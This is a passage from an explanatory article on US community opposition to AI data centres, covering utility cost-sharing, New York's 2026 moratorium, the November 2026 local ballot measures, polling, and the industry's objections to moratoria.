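The campus is designed to use 280 megawatts. Before supplying that much power, a utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry it and what it would have to build. This is largely a technical negotiation between the utility and the developer, so residents have little say, though state officials have more. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that Texas's governor paused new data-centre connections during an audit of the grid.

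The last stage determines who pays. Suppose a utility with 50,000 households spends $100 million on new equipment for a data centre and recovers the money over 20 years, or $5 million a year before interest. If the data centre uses half of the utility's electricity and customers share the cost by use, households pay the other half, or $50 each a year. If the data centre closes after five years, households must cover the whole $5 million a year, or $100 each, unless the data centre's contract requires it to keep paying.

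A data centre can also lower bills. If households alone were paying the same utility's existing fixed costs of $20 million a year, a data centre that took on half of those costs would save each household $200. Each would come out $150 ahead, as long as the utility did not also need expensive new power plants. Residents therefore have good reason to fight over the terms of the data centre's electricity supply, even if they have lost the fight over the land.

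Data-centre opponents in Georgia used their votes in November 2025, when two Democrats won seats on the elected commission that regulates the state's main electric utility. One of them, Peter Hubbard, says voters' first concern was the cost of living, with data centres a close second, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025).

### Blocked projects and New York's moratorium

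Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, produces the most widely quoted count of blocked projects. It searches public sources such as news reports, court filings and social media.

| Period | Blocked | Delayed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 6 | 10 | $64 billion |
| March to June 2025 | 8 | 9 | $98 billion |

The number of blocked or delayed projects per month roughly tripled, but construction was also booming, so there were more projects to oppose. The dollar totals exaggerate the effect because they include the full value of delayed projects. One of these, a $17 billion development near Atlanta, was on hold because its county had paused data-centre development for 180 days. 10a Labs also sells risk analysis to AI companies, though the report's author says no client pays for the project.

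In April 2026 the AI Now Institute published a policy toolkit for people who want to restrict data centres through state and local government. On 14 July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses for up to a year state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more, while officials study their effects on electricity, water, air and noise. It also directs the state to consider a fund through which developers would pay for grid improvements.

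The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June. BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) reports that the bill combines a one-year pause with permanent rules, including separate electricity and water rates for data centres and a requirement that they use 90 percent renewable energy by 2040. Mayor Mamdani supports this wider moratorium. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reports that lawmakers rallied for it on 2 December. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on the bill.

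The order probably stopped little construction. New York had not attracted the largest data centres, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026), and only six new ones of any size were planned in February. States may find it easier to pause data-centre construction when they have few projects to lose. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring, but its governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

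### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count 45 or 47 measures, probably because they define them differently. Ballotpedia's total of at least 50 covers the whole year (Chen 2026, *Election results 2026*). In every count, Harwood was the industry's only win.

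At least six of these places banned data centres, including Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio, where about three-quarters of voters supported a ban. Many other measures, which some headlines also described as bans, impose a temporary pause, require a public vote on large projects or limit only facilities above a certain size, often 25 megawatts.

Across the country, 77 percent of the roughly 266,000 votes cast on these measures favoured restrictions. The campaigners won even though the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by the opposition group Data Center Resistance. But the communities that voted were not typical, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions and so reached the ballot in places where opponents were already organised.

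Polls are a better guide to national opinion. In March, Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, as Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) reports. An August survey published by the energy and climate news site Heatmap put local opposition at 75 percent, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Most Republicans are also opposed, which helps explain why the campaigns succeed in states that vote for Trump.

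It is less clear how much people care. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But almost nobody names AI unprompted when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. Voters can easily agree that an issue matters when a pollster mentions it.

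Campaigners also cite election results. Slade and colleagues at More Perfect Union, a co-host of the People's AI Assembly, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium, but they don't say how many candidates who supported one lost. Democrats did well everywhere that year, so a fair test would compare these candidates with other Democrats in similar districts.

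### Were these votes about AI?

The writers' and actors' contracts directly address how studios use AI, and SB 947 restricts a particular use of software. The Kenyan lawsuits are mainly about trauma and dismissal, which moderators would face even if nobody trained a model on their work.

Most of the data-centre results came from disputes over electricity, water, land or the right to be consulted. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an organiser in northern Florida who says people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. In Gallup's March poll, 72 percent of respondents cited concerns about the environment or quality of life. A 25-megawatt limit applies whatever the computers are for, although it mostly affects the very large sites that AI companies want.

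The two kinds of concern overlap. A poll cited by Truthout found that nearly two-thirds of Americans are anxious about AI taking jobs, and some of them may have voted against a data centre for that reason. Black-led groups in Memphis oppose xAI's data centre because of both its pollution and the lack of public oversight. To separate these motives, a pollster could ask people whether they would accept the same building if it served hospitals or streaming video instead of AI, or if its owner paid for all the power equipment it needs.

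### The objections to moratoria

The industry's first objection is that data centres will go elsewhere. Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, told Higgins that they will move to states with friendlier rules (*In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, fears they will move abroad. Relocation seems likely when only one town or state restricts data centres, though nobody has yet measured it. It would be evidence of a shift if, after New York's order, applications rose more in Pennsylvania than in states farther away.

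Moving a project can still benefit the people who would have lived beside it, and some developers might agree to better terms to avoid a delay. But if enough places refuse new data centres, existing ones become more valuable. According to National Law Review, their owners would probably face less competition and could perhaps charge higher rents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of them, so moratoria could strengthen the companies whose power the accountability movement most wants to reduce.

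Communities that refuse data centres also lose money and jobs. Harwood's mayor says the campus will bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, about $1,750 per resident, and one councillor feared that the developer might remove the site from the town if the measure passed. But North Dakota exempts the project's computers and cooling systems from its 5 percent sales tax. The state would give up $100 million on $2 billion of exempt equipment, so a town can gain from such a deal even if the state does not. Defenders of the exemption reply that without it there might be no project to tax.

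Data centres create few permanent jobs relative to the investment, but they create many construction jobs, which often go to union members. This divides the movement. In Illinois, a bill on data centres' use of water and energy stalled again in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that environmental groups blamed proposals from organised labour as well as from the industry.

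For the accountability movement, the most serious objection to campaigning against data centres is that blocking one doesn't change how anyone uses AI. The supermarket's hiring software could run in a data centre in Ohio or Ireland and reject the same applicants. If enough places restrict construction, computing power could become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow the training of the largest models. But the companies would decide which uses to cut, and they would probably keep the most profitable ones.

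New York's governor, Hochul, has treated the two issues differently. She made her moratorium a key part of her campaign for re-election. But in November she vetoed a bill that would have made every generative AI service warn users on screen that its answers may be wrong, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously, but trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, and Hochul said it was too broad and might violate free-speech protections.
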